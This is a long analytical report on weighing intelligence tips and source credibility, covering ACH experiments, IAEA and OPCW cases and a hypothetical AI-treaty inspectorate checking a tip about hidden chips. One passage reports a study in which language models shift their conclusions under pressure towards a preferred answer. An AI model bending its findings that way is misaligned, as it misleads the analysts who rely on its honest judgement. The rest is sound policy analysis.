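POP stands for past opposition practices. If this state has used decoy sites before, the analyst might raise the starting probability of planting from 5 per cent to 10 or 15. A clean record is less reassuring than it looks, because it omits any deception that was never discovered.

MOSES stands for manipulability of sources. The electrician may have children at home whom the security police could threaten. The foreign service could also be unreliable, if an opponent has recruited its interpreter or if it has its own reasons for wanting the warehouse searched.

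EVE stands for evaluation of evidence. The analyst checks whether the payroll came from somewhere the state couldn't tamper with, and whether the electrician's original words meant "centrifuges" or only "tall machines". The analyst gives the power supply more weight if it would be expensive to fake.

MOM and POP mainly help set the starting probability, while MOSES and EVE help with the figures in the cells. None of them has a scoring rule, so two analysts could give the same answers and still reach different conclusions. The experiments on ACH did not test the checklists.

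### What happened when people used ACH

Early tests of ACH had mixed results. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Lehner and Adelman tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In their 2008 experiment with 24 participants, ACH reduced the bias among people with no experience of analysis but not among those with experience, who had shown less of it to start with. Another study that year used nine groups of three students, but all of them used ACH, so the study had no comparison group. A 2017 review nevertheless called the evidence for ACH "highly credible", a conclusion that Mandel and colleagues reject.

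Their own experiment involved 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience. Trainers taught ACH to a randomly chosen 25 of them in a half-day session before the experiment, and to the rest afterwards. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) uses the same 50 analysts, so the two papers are not independent tests.

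The analysts had to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and had 12 facts about him, such as his languages and whether he had a job. They also knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. Under Bayes' rule, he was most likely a Conda, with a probability of 46 per cent.

| Result | ACH group | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
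| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in probabilities | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total for the four tribes (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Final conclusion matched their earlier working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The differences in the first three rows were not statistically significant, and with so few people the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Random guesses would have had an average error of 33 points, so neither group did well. ACH did help analysts recognise which facts were useful. Their ratings correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, against 0.17 for the other group. But analysts whose ratings were better did not give more accurate probabilities.

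Only 5 of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule to count just the evidence against each tribe. Most weighed evidence on both sides, as did most of the untrained analysts, so the bias that ACH is meant to correct was not common in either group. Those who broke the rule were probably right to do so, because ignoring supporting evidence would have discarded information.

The task was hard for ACH. By the experiment's figures, the 12 facts alone slightly favoured the Acanda, who made up only 5 per cent of the population. An analyst therefore needed the population shares to reach the right answer, and ACH has no step for including them. The difficulty was realistic, because real questions have starting probabilities too.

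Martha Whitesmith's 2016 experiment used more realistic material, a disguised version of the intelligence on Iraq's biological and nuclear weapons. It tested the version of ACH that the British government taught its analysts. *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias* (2020) reports that this version had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias or on the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first or last.

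In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case and either training in the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) or general information about bias. Both groups mostly chose questions that might clear the suspect, and their estimates of guilt were similar. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the ACH matrix.

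Karvetski and Mandel ran the experiment that comes closest to testing how people judge informants. They asked 227 Canadian graduates, who were not analysts, whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check and two informants with letter-and-number grades. The participants first estimated how likely a claim with each grade was to be true. On average they said 83 per cent for A1, 59 per cent for C3 and 44 per cent for F3, so they again treated a source of unknown reliability as a bad one.

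The researchers then used each person's own figures to work out what that person should have concluded. ACH users came no closer to that conclusion than the other participants. They were also slightly less consistent between pairs of cases with the same structure, though the difference was on the edge of statistical significance. Some participants had said that a particular grade meant a report had a 50 per cent chance of being true. A report with that grade should not have changed their conclusions, but in the ACH matrices it had about a third of the effect of a report that was certain to be true. The experiment measured how well participants' conclusions fitted their own beliefs, not how accurate those conclusions were.

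Bayesian methods did not do well in practice either. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a procedure that broke Bayes' rule into smaller steps. Neither made people more accurate or helped them with overlapping evidence. Statistical corrections worked much better. In the tribe experiment, adjusting each analyst's probabilities to total 100 per cent and then averaging all 50 sets reduced the error by 61 per cent. Averaging only three analysts' sets achieved most of the gain from averaging.

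An agency could also ask a language model to fill in the matrix. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) examined whether 14 leading models changed their conclusions under pressure towards a particular answer, though it did not test ACH. The models most likely to be right under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change their conclusions under that pressure. An agency using a model for ACH should therefore run the same evidence several times, with prompts that hint at different answers, and compare the matrices.

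### The case for a written record

Heuer defends ACH partly for its accuracy and partly because the matrix leaves an audit trail. Colleagues who disagree can find the cell they score differently. In the electrician's case, one analyst might accept every score except the −1 for missing purchases, and the analysts could then investigate how well the service tracks converters. That disagreement would be much harder to locate in a persuasive essay.

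The tribe experiment weakens this argument, because 9 of the 25 ACH users reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix. For those users, the matrix was a poor guide to how they had decided. A reviewer could still have seen the mismatch and asked about it. The experiments measured how well people judged with ACH, but not whether it made their mistakes easier for a second person to find.

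Defenders also say that real intelligence problems are much messier than puzzles with exact percentages. Dhami and colleagues reply that they see no reason for a method that fails on an easy problem to succeed on a harder one. This answers only part of the objection, because everyone in the tribe experiment received the four possible answers in advance. The experiment therefore did not test whether ACH helps people think of an explanation they would have missed, which could have been the most useful step in judging Curveball's reports.

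An agency could keep the list of explanations and the written record but drop the scoring rule. Three analysts could estimate the probabilities separately, and the agency could average their estimates. Each of these parts has some support, but the experiments did not test them together.

### When deception explains everything

Heuer wanted analysts to keep deception on their list of hypotheses even when they had no evidence of it, because a good deception leaves little evidence. His example is India's nuclear tests of May 1998, which came after American intelligence had reported no indication that India would test soon. Heuer argued that analysts should have asked whether they could expect to see preparations if India was hiding them. In an earlier paper, *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception: A Cognitive Process Approach* (1981), he concluded that deception seldom fails when it exploits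 what the target already believes.

The Nosenko affair shows the opposite danger. Some CIA officers in the 1960s practised "mirror reading", in which a source's errors could look like signs of a Soviet plot and even accurate reports could look like bait. A later CIA study found that this impeded the development of new sources.

ACH can encourage such thinking because it ranks highest the explanation with the least evidence against it, and evidence rarely counts against a flexible explanation. In the electrician's case, an analyst might argue that a clever planner would tell him to say the machines were covered because it sounds honest. That argument would remove the −2 from the "planted" column and tie planting with honest error for the top rank.

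Probabilities make this move harder. If the analyst puts the chance that a planted source would mention covers at 60 per cent instead of 10, the probability that the source was planted rises from 3 to 15 per cent, still far below the probability of honest error. The analyst also has to accept that a planted source would claim a clear view no more than 40 per cent of the time, and so can't later say that a clear view was just what they would have expected from one.

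It helps to write down such predictions before the next evidence arrives. Heuer allowed analysts to set aside the hypothesis of deception after a systematic search had found no sign of it, but they need to decide in advance how much searching is enough. The CIA analysts who thought the wall on Curveball's route might be temporary could have specified beforehand how long it would have to stand before they gave up that idea.

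## How international bodies without agents have handled allegations since 2003

UN inspectors settled the question of the wall at Curveball's site with one visit in 2003. International bodies that monitor governments recruit no agents, but they can sometimes settle an allegation in the same way. They have to test allegations that come from rival states, exiles, victims and occasionally insiders.

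### How the IAEA treats a tip

The IAEA's statute asks member states to share information that would help its work. In 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's hidden nuclear programme, the Agency told its Board of Governors that it would also use information states had collected by "national means", which includes spying. In 1992, the Board confirmed that the Agency could look for nuclear material a state had not declared.

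The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explains how the Agency handles "third-party information", meaning anything that a state, organisation or individual volunteers about another state. This is a very small part of the information the Agency receives, since governments send it about 700,000 accounting entries on their own nuclear material each year. The Agency says that some third-party information proved accurate and some lacked credibility, but gives no figures.

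A specialist first checks a tip for technical flaws and relevance. The staff responsible for the state concerned then compare the tip with that state's declarations, earlier inspections, satellite images and published material. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the database they use for published material. It collects news, papers and social media posts twice a day, and software ranks each item by likely relevance before an analyst keeps or discards it.

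If the tip still looks serious, the IAEA asks the accused state about it, which it says resolves most cases. Otherwise, it may ask to visit and wipe surfaces to collect particles, which laboratories compare with the state's declared nuclear work. Staff check for mislabelled samples and contamination before they raise a mismatch. Asking first is fair to an innocent state, but it also gives a guilty state time to remove evidence.

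### The "alleged studies"

In 2005 the Agency learned that a member state had obtained more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides and engineering drawings, as well as videos, that appeared to come from a secret Iranian weapons project. They covered the production of a uranium compound called green salt, tests of high explosives, and changes to let the Shahab 3 missile carry a new payload. The Agency called them the "alleged studies".

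The International Atomic Energy Agency showed Iran some of the material in 2008. Iran replied with a 117-page assessment that confirmed some of the names of people, places and organisations but dismissed the documents as forgeries, mostly because of their form and format. The confirmed names are weak evidence that the documents are authentic, because a competent forger would also use real names.

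Common Dreams' *IAEA Conceals Evidence Iran Documents Were Forged* (2009) reports that letters about highly sensitive military work carried no security markings. An official who defended the Agency conceded that this could damage the documents' credibility but said it was "not a killer argument", because the states that supplied them might say they had removed the markings. According to the article, an intelligence service would be unlikely to remove markings that helped to prove the papers genuine. But markings can include a copy number, which might show Iran whose copy had leaked. The missing markings therefore justify some suspicion and asking the supplier to explain their absence.

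The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) called the information "overall, credible" and explained why. Agency staff had met the supplying state several times to ask about that state's forensic tests and underlying sources. More than ten states had provided other material, such as financial and travel records. The Agency had also interviewed people involved, including a member of the smuggling network that sold Iran nuclear technology. The information was consistent in its technical content, names and dates.

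Agreement among more than ten states is strong evidence only if they had separate sources, and allied intelligence services often exchange reports. The Agency called the sources independent, but readers of its public report cannot check this. The Agency's own findings are better evidence. For example, it confirmed by three routes, including an interview with him, that a foreign explosives expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. One member state had told the Agency that he spent much of his career working on his own country's nuclear weapons programme. Iran said that he came to help make tiny industrial diamonds, so confirming his presence did not establish what he was doing there.

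### The final assessment of 2015

In July 2015 Iran and the IAEA agreed a timetable for resolving these questions by the end of the year. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) reported mixed results.

The documents described workshops that had made parts for the missile project. Inspectors visited two of them and found that their features and capabilities matched the description. A forger would have needed detailed knowledge of the workshops to describe them accurately, so the match is some of the best evidence that the documents were real.

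Other findings fit either theory. The Agency judged the green salt process technically flawed and worse than one Iran already had in its declared programme. A small military team working in secret might have produced a poor design, but so might a forger who did not know about the better one. The Agency also found that computer studies supplied by member states shared some wording and dimensions with papers Iranian scientists had published. The same scientists may have written both, or somebody may have copied from the published papers.

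The Agency also corrected itself. It downgraded one piece of evidence about neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb, and revised the location of a large explosives experiment. In 2011 it had written that Iran carried out the experiment "in the region of Marivan", a town near the Iraqi border. In 2015 it said the experiment took place at a location called "Marivan". Inspectors who searched around the town would have found nothing, and might have blamed the source for a mistake in the reporting.

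The dispute over Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, shows how requesting access can give a state time to alter a site before inspectors arrive. Member states had told the Agency that Iran installed a large steel chamber there in 2000 for explosives tests. The Agency asked to see the building in February 2012. Over the next three years, satellite images showed work on its walls and roof, the demolition of five nearby structures and the scraping of the ground over a wide area. The Agency's head entered the building in September 2015 and found no chamber.

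The visit still produced evidence. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the samples contained no trace of them. Iran also offered an aerial photograph to dispute the Agency's images, so the Agency obtained new ones, which again indicated a large cylinder at the site in the summer of 2000. These results weakened Iran's explanation but did not prove what the building was for. The Agency said Iran's work on the site had "seriously undermined" its ability to carry out checks.

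The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated work relevant to developing a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003, and that some work continued afterwards. The work had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific research and acquiring some relevant skills, and the Agency had no credible sign of it after 2009. It never ruled on whether particular documents were genuine, and did not have to, because its conclusion rested on several kinds of evidence.

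### The warehouse at Turquzabad

In September 2018 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that Iran was hiding nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran. Israel was Iran's declared enemy and had a strong motive to accuse it. But Netanyahu named a place, so inspectors could test the accusation without knowing who Israel's source was.

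They took samples there in 2019 and found man-made uranium particles, according to the IAEA (2025). Iran had never declared the site. Suppose an inspector had given the accusation a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that samples would contain such particles 80 per cent of the time if Iran had kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment there, and 2 per cent of the time if it had not. The find would raise the probability that the accusation was true to 98 per cent.

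Iran blamed sabotage or a "malicious act" for the contamination, and said in 2025 that its security authorities had recently found further clues. An inspector who took this seriously might raise the estimated chance of finding particles at an innocent site from 2 per cent to 10 per cent, but the accusation would still be 89 per cent likely to be true. In June 2025 Rafael Grossi, the Agency's director general, told the Board that Iran had failed to give technically credible explanations (UN News, 2025).

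The Agency published its conclusion in May 2025, six years after taking the samples. The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) quotes its finding that Turquzabad had stored nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment or both from 2009 to 2018. What was stored there came from a secret programme that ran at three other sites until the early 2000s and used some undeclared nuclear material. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that the Agency had not previously said the four sites were directly connected. In 2015 the Agency had found no sign of an undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had belatedly admitted.

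The particles show that uranium was present, but not how much there was or who put it there, so the Agency had to work out the site's history from other evidence. It had even less evidence at Lavisan-Shian, which Iran had cleared completely by early 2004. Inspectors sampled the other three sites in 2019 and 2020, but not that one. The Agency still concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities there, according to The Jakarta Post.

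### Iran since the bombing

In June 2025, about two weeks after the May report, Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined in later that month. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since the attacks or said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. In the quarter before the Board's November 2026 meeting, the Agency inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

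Iran also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025. In September 2026 four Western governments complained that the Agency did not know exactly where the plant was (UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026)). By November the Agency was "increasingly concerned" about the plant (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). Iran replied that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)).

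Any new tip about the missing uranium would therefore be much harder to test than the one about Turquzabad. The Agency could still study satellite images and ask questions, but it could not take samples. Iran's refusal also does not prove that it has hidden anything, because a government that had hidden nothing could still fear that inspectors' findings would help its enemies choose targets.

### Chemical weapons and the Douma dispute

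The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a stronger right of entry on paper. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, and that state may not refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

No state has used this power since the treaty took effect in 1997. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that nobody invokes such inspections when a great power protects the violator. The accuser must also accuse openly, may have to reveal intelligence, and looks foolish if inspectors find nothing.

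In 2014, the OPCW's director-general instead set up a Fact-Finding Mission for Syria, which Russia protected. The mission's best-known case concerned Douma, a town near Damascus, where medical workers said an attack on 7 April 2018 had killed more than 40 people. The Quint reports that security problems kept the investigators away for several days, raising fears that evidence could degrade or disappear. They then took samples, interviewed witnesses and studied the victims' symptoms and the damage from two gas cylinders.

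In March 2019, OPCW inspectors found reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, in Syria, according to DW's *OPCW confirms chemical attack in Syria* (2019). Their mandate did not allow them to say who.

Critics attacked how the OPCW reached this finding. *Briefing note on the final report of the OPCW fact-finding mission* argues that the director-general had interfered, that the report came out long after the Convention's 30-day deadline, and that the team leader probably did not write it. The Executive Council voted down a proposal to let the whole team brief it. Two former inspectors also disagreed with the result. One had concluded in an engineering assessment, later leaked, that the cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. That would have supported the Syrian and Russian claim that rebels had staged the attack.

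The OPCW answered in 2020 that the two men had incomplete information and that much of the analysis had taken place without them. The argument about the deadline is also weaker than it looks, because the Convention sets the deadline for formal investigations that a state requests, and the Fact-Finding Mission worked under a separate arrangement. But the OPCW could have published the engineer's assessment beside its own and explained why it disagreed, so that readers learned of the dispute from the OPCW rather than from a leak.

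A separate OPCW team, with a mandate to identify those responsible, investigated Douma again from January 2021 to December 2022. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, Rudaw reports. UN News' *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian Government was behind deadly chlorine gas attack* reports that some residents, knowing that chlorine sinks, moved to higher floors, where a cylinder was releasing the gas, which helps to explain the deaths.

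The second investigation considerably strengthens the finding, though it was not fully independent because the same organisation conducted it and could draw on some of the same evidence. The OPCW may have handled dissent badly, as the critics say, but that does not show that rebels staged the attack.

### UN human rights inquiries

The UN sets up commissions of inquiry and fact-finding missions to investigate reports of serious abuses. They usually have no right to enter a country and no laboratory, so they depend on witnesses much more than the IAEA does.

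In its guidance, the UN human rights office tells investigators to judge the reliability of the source separately from the validity of the information, much as in the letter-and-number grade. For the source, they consider how the person knows, what interest the person has in the outcome and whether the person has been truthful about other things. For the information, they consider whether it is consistent, detailed and supported by independent material.

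Investigators interview each witness privately, with an interpreter the witness has no reason to fear. They first explain how the inquiry might use the account and ask for consent. As in a cognitive interview, the witness gives a free account before the investigator asks about dates, places and what the witness personally saw. Investigators avoid leading questions and stop if the interview is causing harm. Afterwards they record the account and their view of the witness's credibility. They keep names confidential, so the accused government usually cannot question the witness. The trial in *Kostovski* had the same problem.

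This is one reason inquiries do not decide guilt. Rudaw reports that they usually ask only whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that something happened, meaning that the available information would give a sensible person good reason to believe it. This standard is closer to what a prosecutor needs to open a case than to what a court needs to convict, and nobody has attached a percentage to it.

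Some investigators use more than one level of certainty, so readers can see which findings are strongest. In March 2024 Pramila Patten, the UN's envoy on sexual violence in conflict, reported on the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023. She found "clear and convincing information" that captors had sexually abused some hostages, and "reasonable grounds to believe" that attackers had committed rape at several places that day. Her team also judged at least two widely repeated allegations unfounded.

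The commission on North Korea, which reported in 2014, shows how an inquiry's findings can hold up when a witness proves unreliable. The government refused to let it in, so it heard more than 80 people at public hearings and interviewed about 240 in confidence. In January 2015 its best-known witness, the former prisoner Shin Dong-hyuk, admitted that he had changed important places and dates in his story. North Korea said that this discredited the whole report. Michael Kirby, who had chaired the commission, replied that its findings did not depend on one man. This was a strong answer because the commission had heard more than 300 witnesses, although exiles who know each other and have heard the same stories count as fewer than 300 independent sources.

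### Access, independence and inspection

| | Access to the original source | Independence from the accuser | Power to check on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Rare; it usually questions the state that supplied the tip | Partial; it needs states' tips but collects its own samples and images | Broad legal rights, which a state can defy |
| OPCW | Good in Douma, where it interviewed witnesses itself | Partial; its own staff investigate, but member states dispute the results | The strongest right on paper, which no state has used |
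| UN human rights inquiries | Good; they interview victims and witnesses | Fairly good; most evidence comes from individuals, though exile groups may introduce them | Usually none without the government's consent |

Human rights investigators can ask a refugee how he knows something, but seldom see the prison he describes. The IAEA has often never met the person who reported a building, but its inspectors can sometimes take samples there. At Turquzabad, physical evidence made the accuser's motives almost irrelevant, because uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later and because Iran let them in.

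## What an AI inspectorate without agents could use

No international body can yet send inspectors into an AI project, and by early December 2026 governments had not agreed to create one. The UN has a scientific panel on AI and a forum called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both dating from August 2025. Their task is to assess evidence and build agreement between countries, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

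Some governments want binding government oversight of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a Finnish and Norwegian appeal for such oversight, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The same week, Singapore's foreign minister raised the idea of a UN convention and an institution that would do for AI some of what the IAEA does for nuclear technology.

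On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states for a framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) describes a request to begin discussions, which is far from a treaty, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

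The United States is openly opposed. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) quotes a White House adviser's warning that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". It also mentions a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in September President Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement mainly on self-regulation. The governments behind the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) accept that no state, company or organisation can manage all the risks alone, but this falls well short of agreeing to admit inspectors.

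### "Credible information" in the draft treaty

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a private proposal from If Anyone Builds It, has the most detailed rules on tips. It accompanies a 2025 book which argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would lead to human extinction. The drafters stress that they are not policymakers and offer the text as an illustration. Their treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency and ban large training runs. Owners would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

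Under *Article X* from If Anyone Builds It, an Information Consolidation division would receive intelligence from states and reports from insiders, who could stay anonymous. The agency could carry out a challenge inspection "upon credible information about dangerous AI activities" if a majority of its 15-member council approved. The host country would have to grant access within 24 hours and could receive at most 20 such inspections a year.

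The draft defines many terms, but not "credible". Insiders qualify for protection against retaliation if they provide credible information in good faith, so an engineer cannot be sure of protection before reporting. Another article allows states, as a last resort, to use sabotage or military force on "credible evidence". The drafters surely did not mean the same evidence to justify both inspecting a building and bombing it, but the text does not set separate standards. In the American reports on Curveball, "credible" apparently meant only that the trucks he described were technically possible.

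The draft's voting rule would also make an inspection harder to approve than the chemical weapons rule would. On a council of 15, the draft would normally require eight votes in favour, while the chemical weapons rule would let an inspection go ahead unless 12 members voted against it.

A revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), gives the two leading AI powers much more control. Its council starts with the United States and China as its only members and approves inspections by consensus, so either could block an inspection of itself. The technical body must also pass all its information to both governments unfiltered, so an engineer who reported a secret Chinese project would have to assume that the Chinese government would read the report. The draft also contains a promise to protect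 insiders' identities, but no explanation of how the two rules fit together.

### A message from an engineer

Suppose the agency exists and receives an anonymous message. The writer claims to be a network engineer in Country B and says a company there is running about 2,000 H100 chips in a closed battery plant. The engineer reports installing very fast links between the chips and hearing from a colleague that the company has been training a model on them for six weeks. The chips supposedly came from a declared data centre, which lists them as defective and awaiting destruction.

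An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 2,000 of them would perform about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations in six weeks, nearly three times the draft's limit of 10²⁴ for a training run. Sixteen chips would need five years to reach the limit. An undeclared cluster of 2,000 chips at the plant would break the rules even if nobody was training anything on it.

Nobody has tried the methods in the table below on reports about AI. The contents of the drafts are on record, but the judgements about what would work are inferences from the experience of intelligence services, police, courts and weapons inspectors. The probabilities in the engineer's case are invented.

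| Method | What it needs | Would the inspectorate have it? | Nearest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter-and-number grade | A record of the source's reports, and other reporting to compare | Rarely | Labels for how the source knows and what inspectors can check |
| Known-fact test | Facts that a real insider would know and an impostor would not | Yes, about declared chips | Confidential chip registers |
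| Interview | Contact with the person | Sometimes, in writing | Questions through the anonymous channel |
| Polygraph | The person in a room, and an existing reason for suspicion | Not with anonymous sources | Checkable details |
| Legal-style threshold | A written standard and an impartial judge | Neither, under the draft | Higher standards for more intrusive steps |
| Validation unit | People who can investigate the source and overrule colleagues | Only partly | A review team that did not handle the tip |
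| Source descriptor | Knowledge of how the report originated | For insiders' messages, but often not for states' tips | Standard questions to the state |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | A good list of explanations and evidence to test them | Yes | Separate probability estimates, averaged |
| Recall of withdrawn reports | A list of everyone who has the report | Only if it controls the copies | Numbered copies and a notice on the report itself |

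### Grading and checking the message

Under NATO's 2003 rules, the engineer's message would get an F6, because the engineer has no track record and the agency has no earlier reporting on the plant. Most insiders will probably report only once, so the agency's files would fill up with F6s, and readers tend to treat an F as a bad mark.

The council would learn more from labels like those the British police use. The engineer is untested, knows about the chips and the links first-hand, and is repeating hearsay about the training. The links give the hearsay some support. Scher and colleagues note that, with the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does.

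The agency would be unusually well equipped for known-fact tests, because states would have to send it registers of their large clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update them every 90 days. An officer could ask the engineer for a few serial numbers from the plant and compare them with the register. The test works only while the register stays secret. Under the revised draft, the United States and China would both have copies, so the test would be nearly useless against a false story from either of them.

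The agency should start with checks that don't reveal the tip, as the detective did with the letter about Sue and Lance Gates. Inspectors would already have continuous access to the declared data centre, so they could count the defective chips as if it were a routine check. The draft treats broken chips as working ones until the agency certifies their destruction. If all 2,000 are missing, the company may have hidden them, but it may also have sold or scrapped them without permission.

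An inspectorate could also use staffing records. *Article IX* of If Anyone Builds It would let the agency monitor where people who had done restricted research now work. Suppose the records show that six of the company's researchers moved in the spring to a small logistics firm near the plant. That is odd, but they may have changed careers because the treaty banned their old work.

Power records are less useful in this case. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how power meters and other sensors could show whether a declared data centre is doing the work its owner claims. The battery plant is undeclared, so it has no such meters. If each chip used about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the plant would draw 2.8 megawatts, which is normal for a factory. To look for signs such as new cooling units on the roof, the agency would have to ask a state for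 satellite images, and that state would then learn where the agency was looking.

### Interviews and polygraphs

If the engineer keeps checking the channel, an officer can ask for a full account and then ask unexpected questions, such as how the racks were arranged or who issued the passes. The officer loses little by not seeing the engineer's face, because people who judge honesty by demeanour do barely better than chance. But written answers give a liar time to prepare, and a frightened source may stop replying.

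The agency could also interview the six researchers, but that would warn the company. Scher (2026) suggests in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a researcher's own country might oversee such interviews to prevent misconduct. Such oversight would protect researchers from abusive inspectors, but few people would accuse their government while its officials were listening.

Scher includes polygraphs among 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on AI research, arguing that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. This is reasonable for someone already under suspicion, but polygraphs are much less useful for screening. Scher puts the number of researchers who matter for frontier AI in the thousands or tens of thousands, so screening them would produce a large number of false alarms, as in the National Research Council's example of ten spies among 10,000 employees.

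### Four explanations for the same evidence

The agency can list possible explanations without knowing who the engineer is. The company may be training a model in secret. It may have hidden the chips but be using them only to run existing models, in which case the colleague was wrong. The engineer may have invented the story, perhaps after a quarrel with the company. Or a rival state may have planted it to get inspectors into a sensitive building. A rival might want that because, as Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative*, the access that shows whether a country is complying can also reveal how its laboratories work and how quickly it can mobilise computing power.

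In Iraq in 2002 and 2003, at best one tip in ten led UN inspectors to something. Suppose the agency therefore starts with a 10 per cent chance that the hidden cluster exists, split equally between training and other uses. The middle rows give the chance of each finding under each explanation.

| | Secret training | Hidden chips, no training | Invented | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 5% | 5% | 80% | 10% |
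| Chips missing from the data centre | 90% | 90% | 5% | 30% |
| New cooling units at the plant | 80% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Researchers' change of employer | 60% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Final probability (rounded) | 59% | 20% | 4% | 16% |

The chance that there is a hidden cluster has risen to 79 per cent. But the calculation assumes that a rival state's planted story would match each of the three findings independently, by chance, when a competent intelligence service would choose a story that fitted facts it already knew. If a planted story had a 50 per cent chance of matching all three findings, instead of 6 per cent, the chance that the story was planted would be 62 per cent, and the chance of a hidden cluster would fall to 36 per cent.

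The hardest gap to fill is in detecting hostile control. An intelligence service that suspects it can meet the source, look into their finances and travel, and watch for odd behaviour. The agency has only a message, but it can ask the sender for something a rival would struggle to provide. Suppose a real engineer at the plant would send correct serial numbers 40 per cent of the time, a rival state 5 per cent and someone inventing the story 1 per cent. Correct numbers would raise the chance of a hidden cluster from 36 to 82 per cent, and silence would lower it to about 26 per cent. If the rival had a copy of the register and could supply the numbers as easily as the engineer, correct numbers would hardly change the estimate.

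### What should count as credible

Like the courts, the agency could require more evidence for more intrusive steps. A plausible, specific story should be enough to check existing records. For a challenge inspection, the agency could require reasonable grounds to believe that a breach has occurred, including at least one finding, independent of the source, that points to the breach itself. The missing chips meet that test, but a battery plant at the right address would not. An anonymous report without physical evidence should never be enough to justify military force.

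Whoever applies the standard should also have no stake in the case, like a judge who reads a police affidavit. But the council's members are governments, and some may be allies or rivals of Country B. Scher suggests that an international judge whose appointment the host country has accepted could issue search warrants. The judge could decide whether the information was credible, and the council could then decide whether the inspection was worth the political consequences.

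The cap of 20 inspections is also a practical reason to set a real standard for the tips that trigger them. If one tip in ten is right, 20 inspections would find about two breaches, compared with about ten if half the tips are right. The number 20 has no technical basis, and the drafters call their figures guesses. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven, and that each figure reflected a political judgement about how much doubt to accept.

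### The descriptor and the choice

If the engineer sends correct serial numbers, the agency's analysts might describe the source to the council like this:

> An anonymous person who claims to be a network engineer reports seeing about 2,000 AI chips at the plant. They say they heard from someone else that the company is training a model. We have not met this person, do not know their name or motive, and have had no earlier reports from them. They sent serial numbers that match chips missing from a declared data centre. A foreign government with access to the register could have supplied the numbers.

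The text makes clear how little the agency knows, but it could also expose the engineer. Perhaps only four people installed those links, and Country B may sit on the council or have allies on it. The agency could replace "a network engineer" with "a person with direct access" and mention the missing chips without the serial numbers. It would lose little, because inspectors found the gap themselves.

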